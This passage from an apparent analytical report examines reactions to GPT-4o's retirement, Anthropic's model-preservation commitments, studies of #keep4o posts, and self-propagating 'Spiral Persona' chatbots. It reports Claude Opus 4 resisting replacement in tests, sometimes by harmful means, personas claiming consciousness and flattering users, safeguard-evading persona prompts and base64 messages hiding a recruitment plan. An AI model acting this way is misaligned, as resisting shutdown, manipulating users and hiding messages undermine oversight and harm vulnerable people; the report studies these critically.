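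Roon's post contained a serious judgment about safety and was cruel to read for anyone who had come to depend on the model. It did not announce company policy, and nothing suggests it influenced the retirement. It may well have strengthened the campaign, since campaigners kept quoting it as proof of contempt.

### Anthropic's alternative

Two days before roon's post, OpenAI's rival Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). The company promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed, but did not promise to act on them.

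Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can still learn from old models. More speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The fourth reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes resorted to harmful ones when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic hoped models would have less reason to behave this way if retirement did not mean deletion.

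The promise costs little to keep because storing weights is far cheaper than running a model for the public. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. In a discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one commenter argued that most of the expense comes from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month would cost almost nothing. Another expected even occasional use to incur most of the cost of running the model full-time.

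Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, whose conversations Andy Ayrey had used to train Truth Terminal. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to everyone with a paid Claude subscription, and to developers on request. One reason for keeping it available was that many people inside and outside Anthropic loved its character. GPT-4o's supporters could not secure continued access to their model.

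Opus 3 also got a newsletter. In its retirement interview, it said it was interested in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company planned to post weekly essays for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them. As with Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal, people gave the model something because of what it had written, but a human proposed what to give. Anthropic has not promised other models the same treatment.

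GPT-4o's supporters cited the precedent but overstated it. *Save GPT-4o* said Anthropic had recognized that users form "morally relevant bonds" with models, but Anthropic had used "morally relevant" only about experiences or preferences that the models themselves might have. Anthropic had also promised to store weights, not publish them. That policy would meet the coalition's minimum request of July 2026, but not its main demand for a copy that anyone could run.

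### Would people defend any familiar feature?

People often complain when a company changes a product they know well, so the campaign for GPT-4o might need no special explanation. OpenAI's decision to retire ChatGPT's older voice modes offers a partial test of this idea. Standard Voice answered with a delay because it converted the user's speech to text, had a language model write a reply and then read the reply aloud. Sizov recalls that OpenAI tried to remove it in September 2025 but dropped the plan after complaints. On 10 November 2026, the company announced that Standard Voice and its successor, Advanced Voice, would end on 11 December. It justified this with another usage figure, that nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT aloud already uses the newer GPT-Live, according to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*.

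Users protested again, and TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes them as a small but vocal group. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* comes from a business owner who runs a Reddit community devoted to the feature, with more than 1,100 members. The organizer praises the voice mode's steady pace, detailed answers and clear turn-taking, and warns that business customers may leave if OpenAI keeps removing things they rely on.

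Developers also plead for software with less personality than GPT-4o. On OpenAI's forum, one worried that the end of an image model would spoil the look of a game, in a thread that drew 21 replies. Another wanted the weights of the video model Sora 2, in a thread that drew 4. Familiarity and practical need can therefore produce the same kinds of request that GPT-4o's supporters made, including the demand for weights. The GPT-4o campaign was far larger, but the model also had far more users, so the difference in size does not show how much its personality contributed.

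Standard Voice is also an imperfect comparison, because people talk with it and some are evidently fond of it. The petition's organizer asks supporters not to base their appeals on ChatGPT being their romantic partner or only companion, and not to threaten self-harm. The organizer says such messages would turn a discussion about a product into one about AI safety. Supporters who follow this advice will give OpenAI practical reasons, even if other reasons matter more to them.

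## What the posts of GPT-4o's defenders say

Petitions and usage figures give some idea of how many people wanted GPT-4o back, and posts on X with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, give some evidence of why. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied English posts from nine days around the first removal in August 2025. Wu used a language model to sort a much larger collection covering eight months. Together, the two studies offer evidence for three explanations: people loved a persona, needed a tool, or resented losing a choice.

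### Lai's nine days

Lai collected 1,482 posts and replies that 381 accounts published between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read all of them and marked each for ten features, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get more work done. About 27% of the posts (402) showed what Lai calls relational attachment, and 13% (192) showed instrumental dependency, meaning practical reliance. Both figures include 93 posts that showed both features. The researchers found none of the ten features in 59% of the posts, so the percentages reflect what people chose to mention and don't show how they divided into camps.

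Some of the attached users wrote about a particular individual. One believed that a companion called Rui could not survive a change of model, and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called the sudden loss of GPT-4o a huge blow to business. Another user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", which could express attachment, a complaint about choice, or both.

The coders agreed on 94.9% of their decisions, but agreement is easy when a feature is rare, because two people who almost never tick a box will nearly always match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

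κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Lai's ten codes averaged about 0.51, which is moderate. Lai relies instead on Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare features and averaged 0.93.

The 27% may be somewhat high. Lai writes that a feature counts only when both coders marked it, but the published shares for individual features match the first coder's. For one-sided emotional bonds, the published share is 21.9%, although the second coder marked them in only 15.5% of posts. The 13% is a poor measure of practical reliance. Only 55 posts received the code for productivity, and one received the code for relying on the model to make decisions. Most of the 192 posts must have qualified another way, apparently through a code for feeling respected, understood and more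 confident, which sounds closer to attachment than to losing a tool.

### Losing a choice and claiming a right

Lai also tested whether people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to protest in the language of rights. Software searched the posts for two lists of words and phrases. Those in the first list indicated a lost choice, on a scale from vague disruption ("suddenly changed") through plain statements ("can't choose") to coercion ("forced"). The second list contained terms such as "rights", "democracy" and "consent".

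Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a lost choice and 14.9% of the rest. The risk ratio divides the first share by the second:

RR = p₁ / p₀ ≈ 1.85

Posts about a lost choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to mention rights (95% confidence interval for the ratio 1.28 to 2.68). Lai found no clear link between explicit mentions of a lost choice and the language of grief or betrayal (ratio 1.12, interval 0.64 to 1.96). Lai connects the result to reactance, the theory that people try to win back a freedom they feel somebody has taken away.

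Of the 31 posts with coercive language, 16 (51.6%) also used rights language. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 35% to 68%, even if each post were an independent observation. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because one person could have written several of the posts.

These few posts also account for the entire overall association between mentioning a lost choice and using rights language. The software found about 83 posts that mentioned a lost choice, and about 23 of them used rights language. Without the coercive posts, about 7 of the remaining 52 did. That is 13%, slightly lower than the share among posts that mentioned no lost choice. Even among the 41 posts that plainly stated that users could not choose, the share was 14.6%.

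The word lists may also explain part of the coercive group's high figure. Lai says the lists were kept separate, but gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive language and "consent" as an example of rights language. If the software used both terms, a single phrase could put a post in both groups. Long posts are also more likely to match both lists. Lai rightly treats the jump as suggestive.

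The software found only about 10% of the posts in which the human coders saw a complaint about lost choice, so the coders' judgments are a better measure of how common these complaints were. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the coders saw at least a hint of such a complaint in about 670 posts (45%) and an explicit one in about 340 (23%). By that count, explicit complaints about choice were nearly as common as attachment.

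### Wu's eight months

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, excluding replies and reposts. The posts date from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the dispute over switching and GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to sort the posts into them. The model labelled 57,419 posts as clear enough to classify. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and each could count towards two reasons.

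| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of OpenAI's decisions | 29.2% |
| Lack of an equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

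Wu separately classified what people demanded. In the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, the most common one was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| Accountability from the company | 46.3% |
| Restore or maintain access | 42.1% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, for example by switching models | 20.8% |
| Give users more control | 19.8% |
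| Stop stigmatizing users and their relationships with AI | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| Make transitions and replacements fair | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model long term or allow independent use | 3.5% |
| Other | 1.4% |
| Compensate users or provide other redress | 1.1% |

Defenders asked for access and nothing else in only 5,132 posts. Access may still have been a major concern, since someone who demands an explanation for GPT-4o's removal presumably wants the model back too.

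Wu's reliability tests are unfinished. So far they cover the reasons but not the demands. Five language models and one human researcher recoded a sample of 200 posts. For the six main reasons, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 among the models, and from 0.61 to 0.72 with the human included. When Wu compared the human's coding with the models' majority coding, kappa was highest for the lack of an alternative, at 0.80, and lowest for personal support, at 0.52, with trust at 0.62. This agreement is high enough to show that the main reasons were all common, but not to rank the four that are within nine percentage points of each other.

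An earlier analysis shows how much the results depend on the categories used. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file citing a classification of the same number of posts from the same months. Trust was again the most common category, at 36%, but only 18% of posts cited the failure of substitutes, compared with 28% in Wu's analysis.

### A few people wrote many of the posts

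Accounts averaged 3.9 posts each in Lai's collection (1,482 / 381) and 9.9 in Wu's (61,846 / 6,270). Wu's average is higher partly because the collection covers eight months instead of nine days. More than half of Lai's accounts posted only once, though, while the busiest posted 79 times. The ten most active accounts wrote 416 posts, or 28% of Lai's total, which is more than the number of posts that showed relational attachment.

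The percentages in both studies are therefore shares of posts, not of people. A few of the busiest accounts could have raised the share for attachment by several points if they cared mainly about companionship. Repeated posts by the same person also make Lai's confidence intervals too narrow, because the usual calculation treats each post as independent. Some accounts may not have belonged to individuals, since Lai kept posts from organizations and automated accounts.

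The accounts also don't represent GPT-4o's users in general. Wu's 6,270 accounts are less than 1% of the estimated 800,000 people who were still choosing the model in January 2026, though that estimate is disputed. People who liked GPT-4o but accepted its replacement had little reason to use a hashtag demanding GPT-4o's return.

### A persona, a tool or a choice

Lai and Wu both found that attachment was one of the most common themes but far from the only one. Lai's coders found it in 27% of posts. Wu's most common reason was trust and relationships, but only 15% of the posts that Wu could classify gave it. It makes sense that Wu's figure is lower than Lai's, because Wu did not count a post that only expressed grief as giving a reason.

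Ordinary dependence on a tool seems to have been less important, at least among people who posted. In Lai's collection, 3.7% of posts mentioned productivity. Wu's nearest category, personal support and a history of working together, was the least common of the six main reasons. Of the posts that cited it, 63% also cited trust or a relationship, so many of these users may have treated GPT-4o as both a tool and a companion. People who used GPT-4o only for work may also have been more likely to switch to another model than to join a campaign.

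Anger about losing a choice was widespread and partly separate from affection. In Wu's collection, about a third of the posts that cited users' rights gave no other reason, a larger share than for any other main reason. Still, people seldom campaign for a choice they don't value, so anger at OpenAI and fondness for GPT-4o could easily reinforce each other.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) classified 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Lai studied only English posts, so the study may have understated attachment across the movement. Naito attributes the difference between languages to a Japanese tendency to define oneself through relationships, but did not test this. The sample is small, and Naito classified it with help from GPT-5, the model the users were complaining about.

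Even perfect agreement about people's reasons would not show that GPT-4o caused them to campaign. Wu acknowledges that the reasons people give in posts may not be their underlying motives. Campaigners read each other's posts and pick up arguments that seem to work, so some of the agreement may come from copying. A sincere post about losing a friend doesn't show whether the model's words created the friendship or a lonely person would have bonded with any patient chatbot. Neither Lai nor Wu had the users' conversations with GPT-4o or a comparison group of people who used a different model.

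### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, covering situations such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and seeking romance with the chatbot. The researchers ran every script five times on each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

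| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.115), but the differences on the other two measures were statistically significant. In one script, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was more cautious about giving advice. Keeman and Keeman suggest some users may have taken this caution as a sign of care.

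The study is good evidence that the newer models didn't suddenly stop responding kindly to distress, but much weaker evidence that users imagined the change. All three models had hidden instructions to be "warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which could have reduced any difference in their natural warmth. All three also had a median of 9 out of 10 for empathy, so the judge had little room to score a more empathetic model higher. And GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for most users.

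The scripts also left out much of what people said they missed, so a chatbot can score well for empathy and still feel unfamiliar to them. The simulated user had no history with the model, no pet name for it and no shared jokes, and sent the same next message whatever the model replied.

Keeman and Keeman propose that GPT-4o's replies were less predictable and that people remembered the occasional brilliant ones. They did not test what people remembered, however, and GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's and less than o4-mini's. The scores are also questionable because the judge that assigned them is a product of the first author's company and no human experts checked them. An independent test in which users compared the models without knowing which was which would address the complaint more directly.

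### The campaigners' own survey

Campaigners cite the *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) as evidence of GPT-4o's benefits. Duchesne is a doctoral candidate in plant science, and both researchers disclose that they belong to the campaign and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. They prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. They did not name these organizations to respondents, but told them their answers would support advocacy, public education, policy discussions and legal analysis.

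Duchesne and Xu recruited people in December 2025 through #keep4o and a Reddit community for complaints about ChatGPT, and kept 645 responses. Among GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. About 90% of current users in this group had looked for an alternative that met their needs, and 95% of those who looked had not found one. People who had found one were unlikely to be following #keep4o, so the survey probably undercounted them.

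The survey also asked people to rate their wellbeing from 1 to 10 before they used GPT-4o, while they had stable access, and after August 2025. Current users with a condition reported an average gain of 4.1 points and then a loss of 4.1. By December most of them had had GPT-4o back for about four months, although OpenAI sometimes switched them to other models. The switching may have undone all the benefit, but people were rating their past from memory during a fight over the model, and they knew which answers would help their side.

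The campaign's comparison with antidepressants also comes from this survey. How heavily people said they relied on GPT-4o accounted for 8.4% of the variation in how much they said their lives had improved. This figure reflects only a correlation between two answers on the same questionnaire.

The more hopeful findings about friends and therapists are based on a narrower group of people than the campaign's press release suggests. They come from a February 2026 follow-up that 110 people with disabilities or conditions answered. Only 75 people answered the question about therapists' views.

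The survey still helps show what the posts on X may miss. Among 78 autistic users, 87% said GPT-4o let them communicate without having to "translate" themselves. This benefit is practical but depends on the model's manner, so it doesn't fit well under either "tool" or "companion".

### Replika and Soulmate

People had mourned much weaker chatbots before. Replika is an app that lets users create an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, its maker removed erotic role-play for users everywhere after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users called their altered companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Some of Sydney's fans were also using the word "lobotomized" at about the same time.

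*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from that January and February. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after a different Replika update in June 2023. The removal itself therefore very likely caused the outcry, which is more than Lai or Wu could establish about GPT-4o. The study doesn't show how much of the anger came from losing a partner and how much from losing a feature that people had paid for.

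In a separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). The researchers recruited them through Replika's online communities, with the help of its chief executive, so they were probably more attached to their Replikas than most users.

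Like OpenAI, Replika partly reversed its change. Seven weeks after the Italian order, it let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version of their companion.

The companion app Soulmate shut down completely in September 2023. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, though Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few were merely disappointed.

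Most of Banks's respondents coped by saving their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform, often with the companion's help. GPT-4o's defenders wrote much less about moving, and alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify. Lai attributes this to people seeing their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, as Rui's user did. People who had successfully moved a companion elsewhere probably also had less reason to use the hashtag, because they no longer needed to ask OpenAI for it. The situations differed too, because Soulmate was closing, while OpenAI still had GPT-4o and had already brought it back once.

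## Chatbot personas whose users publish on their behalf

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began posting their chatbots' writings on Reddit, building websites for them and circulating texts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chats. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, the software engineer Adele Lopez called these characters "Spiral Personas", because their writing keeps returning to spirals and recursion.

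Lopez had set out to find people whom chatbots had pushed into psychosis. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites, working by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. Psychosis was the exception. Most users seemed to take their chatbot's mystical ideas at least somewhat seriously, and to feel hopeful and energized by them.

### From awakening to project

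In the typical case, someone with an ordinary, sometimes long-dormant Reddit account became interested in ChatGPT in the first half of April 2025 and later reported having "awakened" it. Around May, the user introduced the persona in public with a few lines of their own, followed by a long statement from the chatbot about its consciousness. The pair often called themselves a "dyad" and signed posts together. The user posted less about their older interests. By June or July, some accounts were publishing almost only the chatbot's text, and users would paste in replies so that two chatbots could converse. Lopez cautions that the timing varied a lot and that she arranged the stages partly for the sake of the narrative.

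The next stage was a joint project. Lopez first called this development very consistent, but in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, she put it at about 30% of cases, which is still high for something that takes so much effort.

Some projects circulated "seeds", short prompts for calling up a similar persona in a stranger's chat. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. Others produced "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that its user can revive it in a new chat or on another company's model. Users also founded forums and websites for what Lopez calls Spiralism, a loose, quasi-religious set of ideas about AI consciousness, and published manifestos, many with the stated aim of getting into later models' training data.

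Lopez was most comfortable with the projects that campaigned for AI rights, which she considered mostly honest. One typical list had ten rights, including existence, refusal, and memory and continuity. The personas often call the loss of memory between chats "the Ache". Lopez thought this might be a sign of sentience, because she knew of no human experience or science-fiction cliché that would explain it. But Sydney had produced messages of distress about its missing memory in 2023, and later models could have learned from accounts of this on the web.

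The oddest exchanges were in base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits that any computer can decode but people cannot read at a glance. Lopez decoded one conversation and found a doctrine of non-violence, followed by a publicity plan with a posting schedule and roles for recruits. She presumes that the users pasting these messages no longer knew what was in them. She does not report that anyone carried out the plan.

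Lopez often describes the persona as the one that starts these projects. In two other accounts, the user takes more of the initiative. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The user pasted the text it wrote into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot then told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior". In the other account, a person who replied to Lopez's essay described spending April to June 2025 in a trance-like state and said they had told the chatbot to condense itself into a short text. The text brought back the same persona on models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it.

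### Why GPT-4o, and why that spring

Lopez traced almost every case to ChatGPT, and inferred from circumstantial evidence that the model was usually GPT-4o. One of the few exceptions was a man who seemed to have used only DeepSeek. People sometimes reported that another company's model had awakened, but she found no direct report of this from anyone who hadn't used ChatGPT first. She concluded that almost any model would adopt such a persona for a user who wanted one, but that GPT-4o was almost the only one to do so unprompted.

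Part of this pattern would appear even if all models were equally prone to it, because so many people used GPT-4o. A footnote in Lopez's essay cites an estimate that GPT-4o answered 65% of ChatGPT queries, so it should account for about two-thirds of ChatGPT cases by popularity alone. Lopez says the "vast majority" of cases involved GPT-4o, presumably more than two-thirds, but does not publish a count by model.

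*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a chatbot audit comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5, provides better support. Research assistants noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and, in one conversation, told the user to "stay with me". They described GPT-5 as calming delusional ideas and avoiding claims of consciousness, although it often began a correction with a remark that seemed to endorse the user's conspiracy theory. These are selected comments, so they don't show how often each behavior occurred, but they don't depend on who chose to post on Reddit.

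The dating is more puzzling, because GPT-4o had been available since May 2024. Lopez found almost nothing like the full sequence before January 2025, then a trickle, then a sudden rise at the start of April. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew at the end of April came too late to have started the rise. Users credited a feature introduced on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but that also came slightly after the rise began. Lopez therefore suspects an update from 27 March, though her only evidence is the timing.

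The end of the boom also suggests that GPT-4o was a cause. Lopez reported for CivAI that about half of the accounts she was tracking stopped posting this material between 7 August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model, and March 2026. Some would have lost interest anyway, and she had no comparison group to show how many. The removal was also brief for subscribers, who could select GPT-4o again within days.

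Several people who replied to Lopez thought the phenomenon was older. One saw its ancestors in LaMDA, Sydney, the Infinite Backrooms and Truth Terminal. Another, John David Pressman, recognized the themes of recursion and the void from a passage by Meta's Llama 2 that he had posted in September 2023, in which the model broke off a story to write about its own workings. In November 2022 he had suggested that, as people posted AI text online, personas that promoted their own copying might become the most common. After these replies, Lopez reworded her claim to say that only the sequence of stages dates from 2025.

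### What a hand search can show

Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern, which limits what their similarities can prove. She calls alchemical triangle symbols a good sign that such a persona is present. If she used the symbols to find cases, that would explain why the cases share them, and she would have missed personas with a different style. The same problem affects her list of risk factors, which includes heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. She did not compare these users with other people who post in the same forums, where an interest in mysticism may be common.

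The proportion of users involved is also unknown. Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. Loupia puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, which would make one known case for every 19,000 users. The true proportion could be much higher, since many people must have had similar conversations without publishing them.

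It is often unclear who wrote a post. Prose in ChatGPT's style may be something the chatbot produced unasked, something the user requested and edited, or the best of many attempts. Some accounts may be automated or writing fiction. The GPT-4o campaign raised the same problem. According to roon, an OpenAI employee quoted by Lopez, many of the private messages asking for the model's return "are clearly written by 4o". Roon found this hair-raising, and Lopez came to wonder whether the model had won defenders only by luck. A simpler explanation is that people who already used GPT-4o for their writing also used it to write their complaints.

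The search establishes that many people published for their chatbots, in strikingly similar language. Journalists found some of these people independently. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* cites a Rolling Stone report of users working together on Reddit and Discord to spread their beliefs. They seem to have had little success. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on an article in The Verge, notes that many of the accounts attracted little or no engagement.

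### Parasites or good causes?

Lopez compares the relationship between user and persona to symbiosis, and calls it parasitism when it harms the user. The term does not imply intent, since parasites such as tapeworms have none. She thinks most of the relationships are harmful, mainly because the chatbot reinforces false beliefs, though she also found benign cases. Writing for CivAI, she quotes a user who spent six months believing that a chatbot might be conscious, until a newer model from another company challenged the chatbot's claims. The first chatbot then told the user, "We were trying to please you," which Lopez points out may itself have been an attempt to please.

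A blogger known as nostalgebraist objected that "parasite" misdescribes the users. He argued that people who believe a sentient being is in trouble will naturally want to help it, and posting its strange writings is an easy way to do so. If they are wrong about the chatbot, their behaviour is misguided altruism, but they still chose it, whereas a parasite's host usually has no choice. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's essay to an account of Christianity that explains how the Bible leads people to copy it but never mentions that Christians think it is true. He found the spiral texts so dull that he doubted anyone would spread them for their style alone.

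Lopez replied that the user's motives don't affect whether the relationship does harm. She compared the user to an ant infected with the fungus Cordyceps, which might feel happy and eager to share the feeling even though the fungus is a parasite. She also doubted that altruism was the whole motive, because the chatbots had given many users an inflated sense of their own importance. Another reader questioned whether the chatbots had caused this, having noticed that people who get into such states often already thought of themselves as neglected geniuses.

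Another defence was that researchers can study how an idea spreads without settling whether it is true. On this view, texts that claim sentience and demand rights will spread best whether or not chatbots are sentient. Nostalgebraist replied that this assumes people tend to believe such claims and act on them, so an account that leaves out people's beliefs could not predict which texts will spread.

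He seems to be right about that, but altruistic acts can harm the person who does them. Somebody who gives their savings to a sham charity acts generously and ends up poorer, and a user who gives up months of evenings to a persona's cause could also be acting generously and be harmed. Whether Lopez's label fits therefore depends on how much harm there was, and her evidence for that is hard to check. She considerately left out most users' specific delusions to avoid exposing them to hostile attention, so readers have to take her word that most cases were harmful.

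### Douglas's pattern of text

In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), the researcher Raymond Douglas asks what the analogy would predict if taken literally, and argues that Lopez misidentified the parasite. In Douglas's view, the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied, which can live in people and in models, and the persona is more like a symptom. The persona's kindness is therefore a poor guide to whether the pattern is safe. A persona might express only goodwill, or real distress about being deleted, and still belong to a pattern that has survived because goodwill and distress get people to pass it on.

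Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend partly on how it spreads. A parasite that needs long contact with its host does better when the host stays well, whereas one that spreads through contaminated water can still spread if it kills its host. By analogy, Douglas expects a persona that depends on a long private relationship to do less harm than one that gets its user to post constantly. Text that spreads by entering training data would depend on the user only until the user had uploaded it.

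Douglas made four predictions and said what would count against some of them. One was that distinct variants would appear, each adapted to a different route, such as private companionship or rapid spread on Reddit. It would count against this prediction if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, or if single personas used several routes at once. The reports so far lean against it. In September 2026 Brinsa still described a single movement centred on the Spiral, whose followers posted messages and tried to build websites, newsletters and custom bots. Lopez had already found that projects often combined several forms. But nobody seems to have surveyed the personas of 2026 systematically, and much of the coverage relies on cases from 2025. Douglas also allowed that variants might take longer to appear if few people were involved.

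He also predicted that features that help the pattern spread, such as demands for continuity and rights, would last, while decoration like spirals and alchemical symbols would drift. Both the demands and the spiral have lasted. The spiral's survival is only weak evidence against him, because anyone who searches for "spiralism" will miss variants that have dropped the spiral. He had also allowed that the spiral might be useful, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

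The third prediction was that if companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would evolve within months. Lopez instead reported a decline after GPT-4o's removal. One commenter on Douglas's essay argued that new cases had stopped appearing at scale once the model was gone. On this view, OpenAI had trained the behaviour into one model by rewarding what users liked, and the seeds and spores were superficial. Lopez did find some cases that seemed to have started after the removal, but the decline fits the commenter's explanation better than Douglas's. It does not fully test the prediction, because OpenAI withdrew a whole model rather than filtering out a particular kind of text, which could have changed to get past the filter.

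Douglas was least sure of his last prediction, that cases would divide into quiet, nearly harmless relationships and dramatic, damaging ones, with fewer in between. Testing it would require measuring harm in a representative sample of users, including those who never post, and no such study has appeared.

Douglas is writing about text, which people revise and copy all the time, so another commenter missed his point by objecting that companies copy language models' weights without errors, and that the models therefore don't evolve. A more serious problem for Douglas is that some cases required little copying. Lopez wrote for CivAI that the behaviour usually seemed to arise spontaneously, and that GPT-4o would produce Spiralism with hardly any encouragement. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published "their" insights, which suggests that the model had given many people the same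 material separately. Douglas suggests a comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that can arise by themselves and then make other proteins misfold. This allows for the spontaneous cases, but if a seed only triggers something already in the model, there is little text for selection to improve.

### Organizations with chatbot members

Some advocates have set up formal organizations and named chatbots as members. The best known is the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR). Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it in December 2024 after conversations with a GPT-4o persona called Maya, according to *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025). He did so months before the updates Lopez blames for the boom, so GPT-4o could inspire this kind of advocacy without them.

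Al-Sibai reports in *New Group Claims AI May Be Aware and Suffering* that UFAIR said it consisted of three humans and seven AIs. The group presents Maya as a co-founder and says it formed at the AIs' request. All seven AIs were characters running on one model, GPT-4o, and a user could have created another in a few minutes. In a press release that October, UFAIR (2025) claimed that its work spanned more than 15 countries. In August 2026, the entry *United Foundation for AI Rights* in Stanford's CodeX TechIndex listed it as an active nonprofit in Houston and gave no funding figure.

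Maya wrote all or part of many of the group's blog posts, but a person had to run the chatbot and publish them. The position in Maya's name is fairly modest. Maya told the Guardian that it didn't claim all AIs were conscious, and that it "stands watch, just in case one of us is". People can accept that argument for caution without believing that Maya feels anything. Nobody outside the group can tell how much of the position came from the model and how much from Samadi.

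The United AI Federation makes bolder claims. Its undated website describes a governing council of more than 30 humans and AIs, equal voting rights for its AI members, and its own crypto token. Nothing outside the site confirms that the council exists. If the council does exist and its AI members are chatbots like Maya, a person must run each of them, and anyone who runs several could control several votes.

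## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to machines

Lemoine, Samadi and the defenders of GPT-4o became known because they did something unusual on behalf of a chatbot. Their stories don't show how many people feel as they did, or whether the chatbot's words caused the feeling. Surveys of the general public give some idea of how common such responses are. To find causes, researchers run experiments that randomly assign people to a machine that pleads or one that doesn't.

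### How many people think chatbots are conscious?

The widely reported figure that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT may be conscious comes from a survey of 300 people that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67% thought it possible that ChatGPT was self-aware or had phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be ChatGPT. The 67% includes everyone who did not rule the idea out completely, so the headline makes their belief sound firmer than it was.

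A follow-up study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), asked 410 Americans in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious). About 57% chose a number above 1, but half of all participants chose 6 or lower, and the average was 21.5. The 57% therefore includes people who chose low numbers such as 6, whose views have little in common with Lemoine's.

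The share who ruled out consciousness was 43%, up from 33% in the survey 13 months earlier. The 2024 participants also took a quiz with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. But people who took the quiz before rating ChatGPT gave ratings at least as high as those who took it afterwards, so the quiz probably doesn't explain the rise in scepticism.

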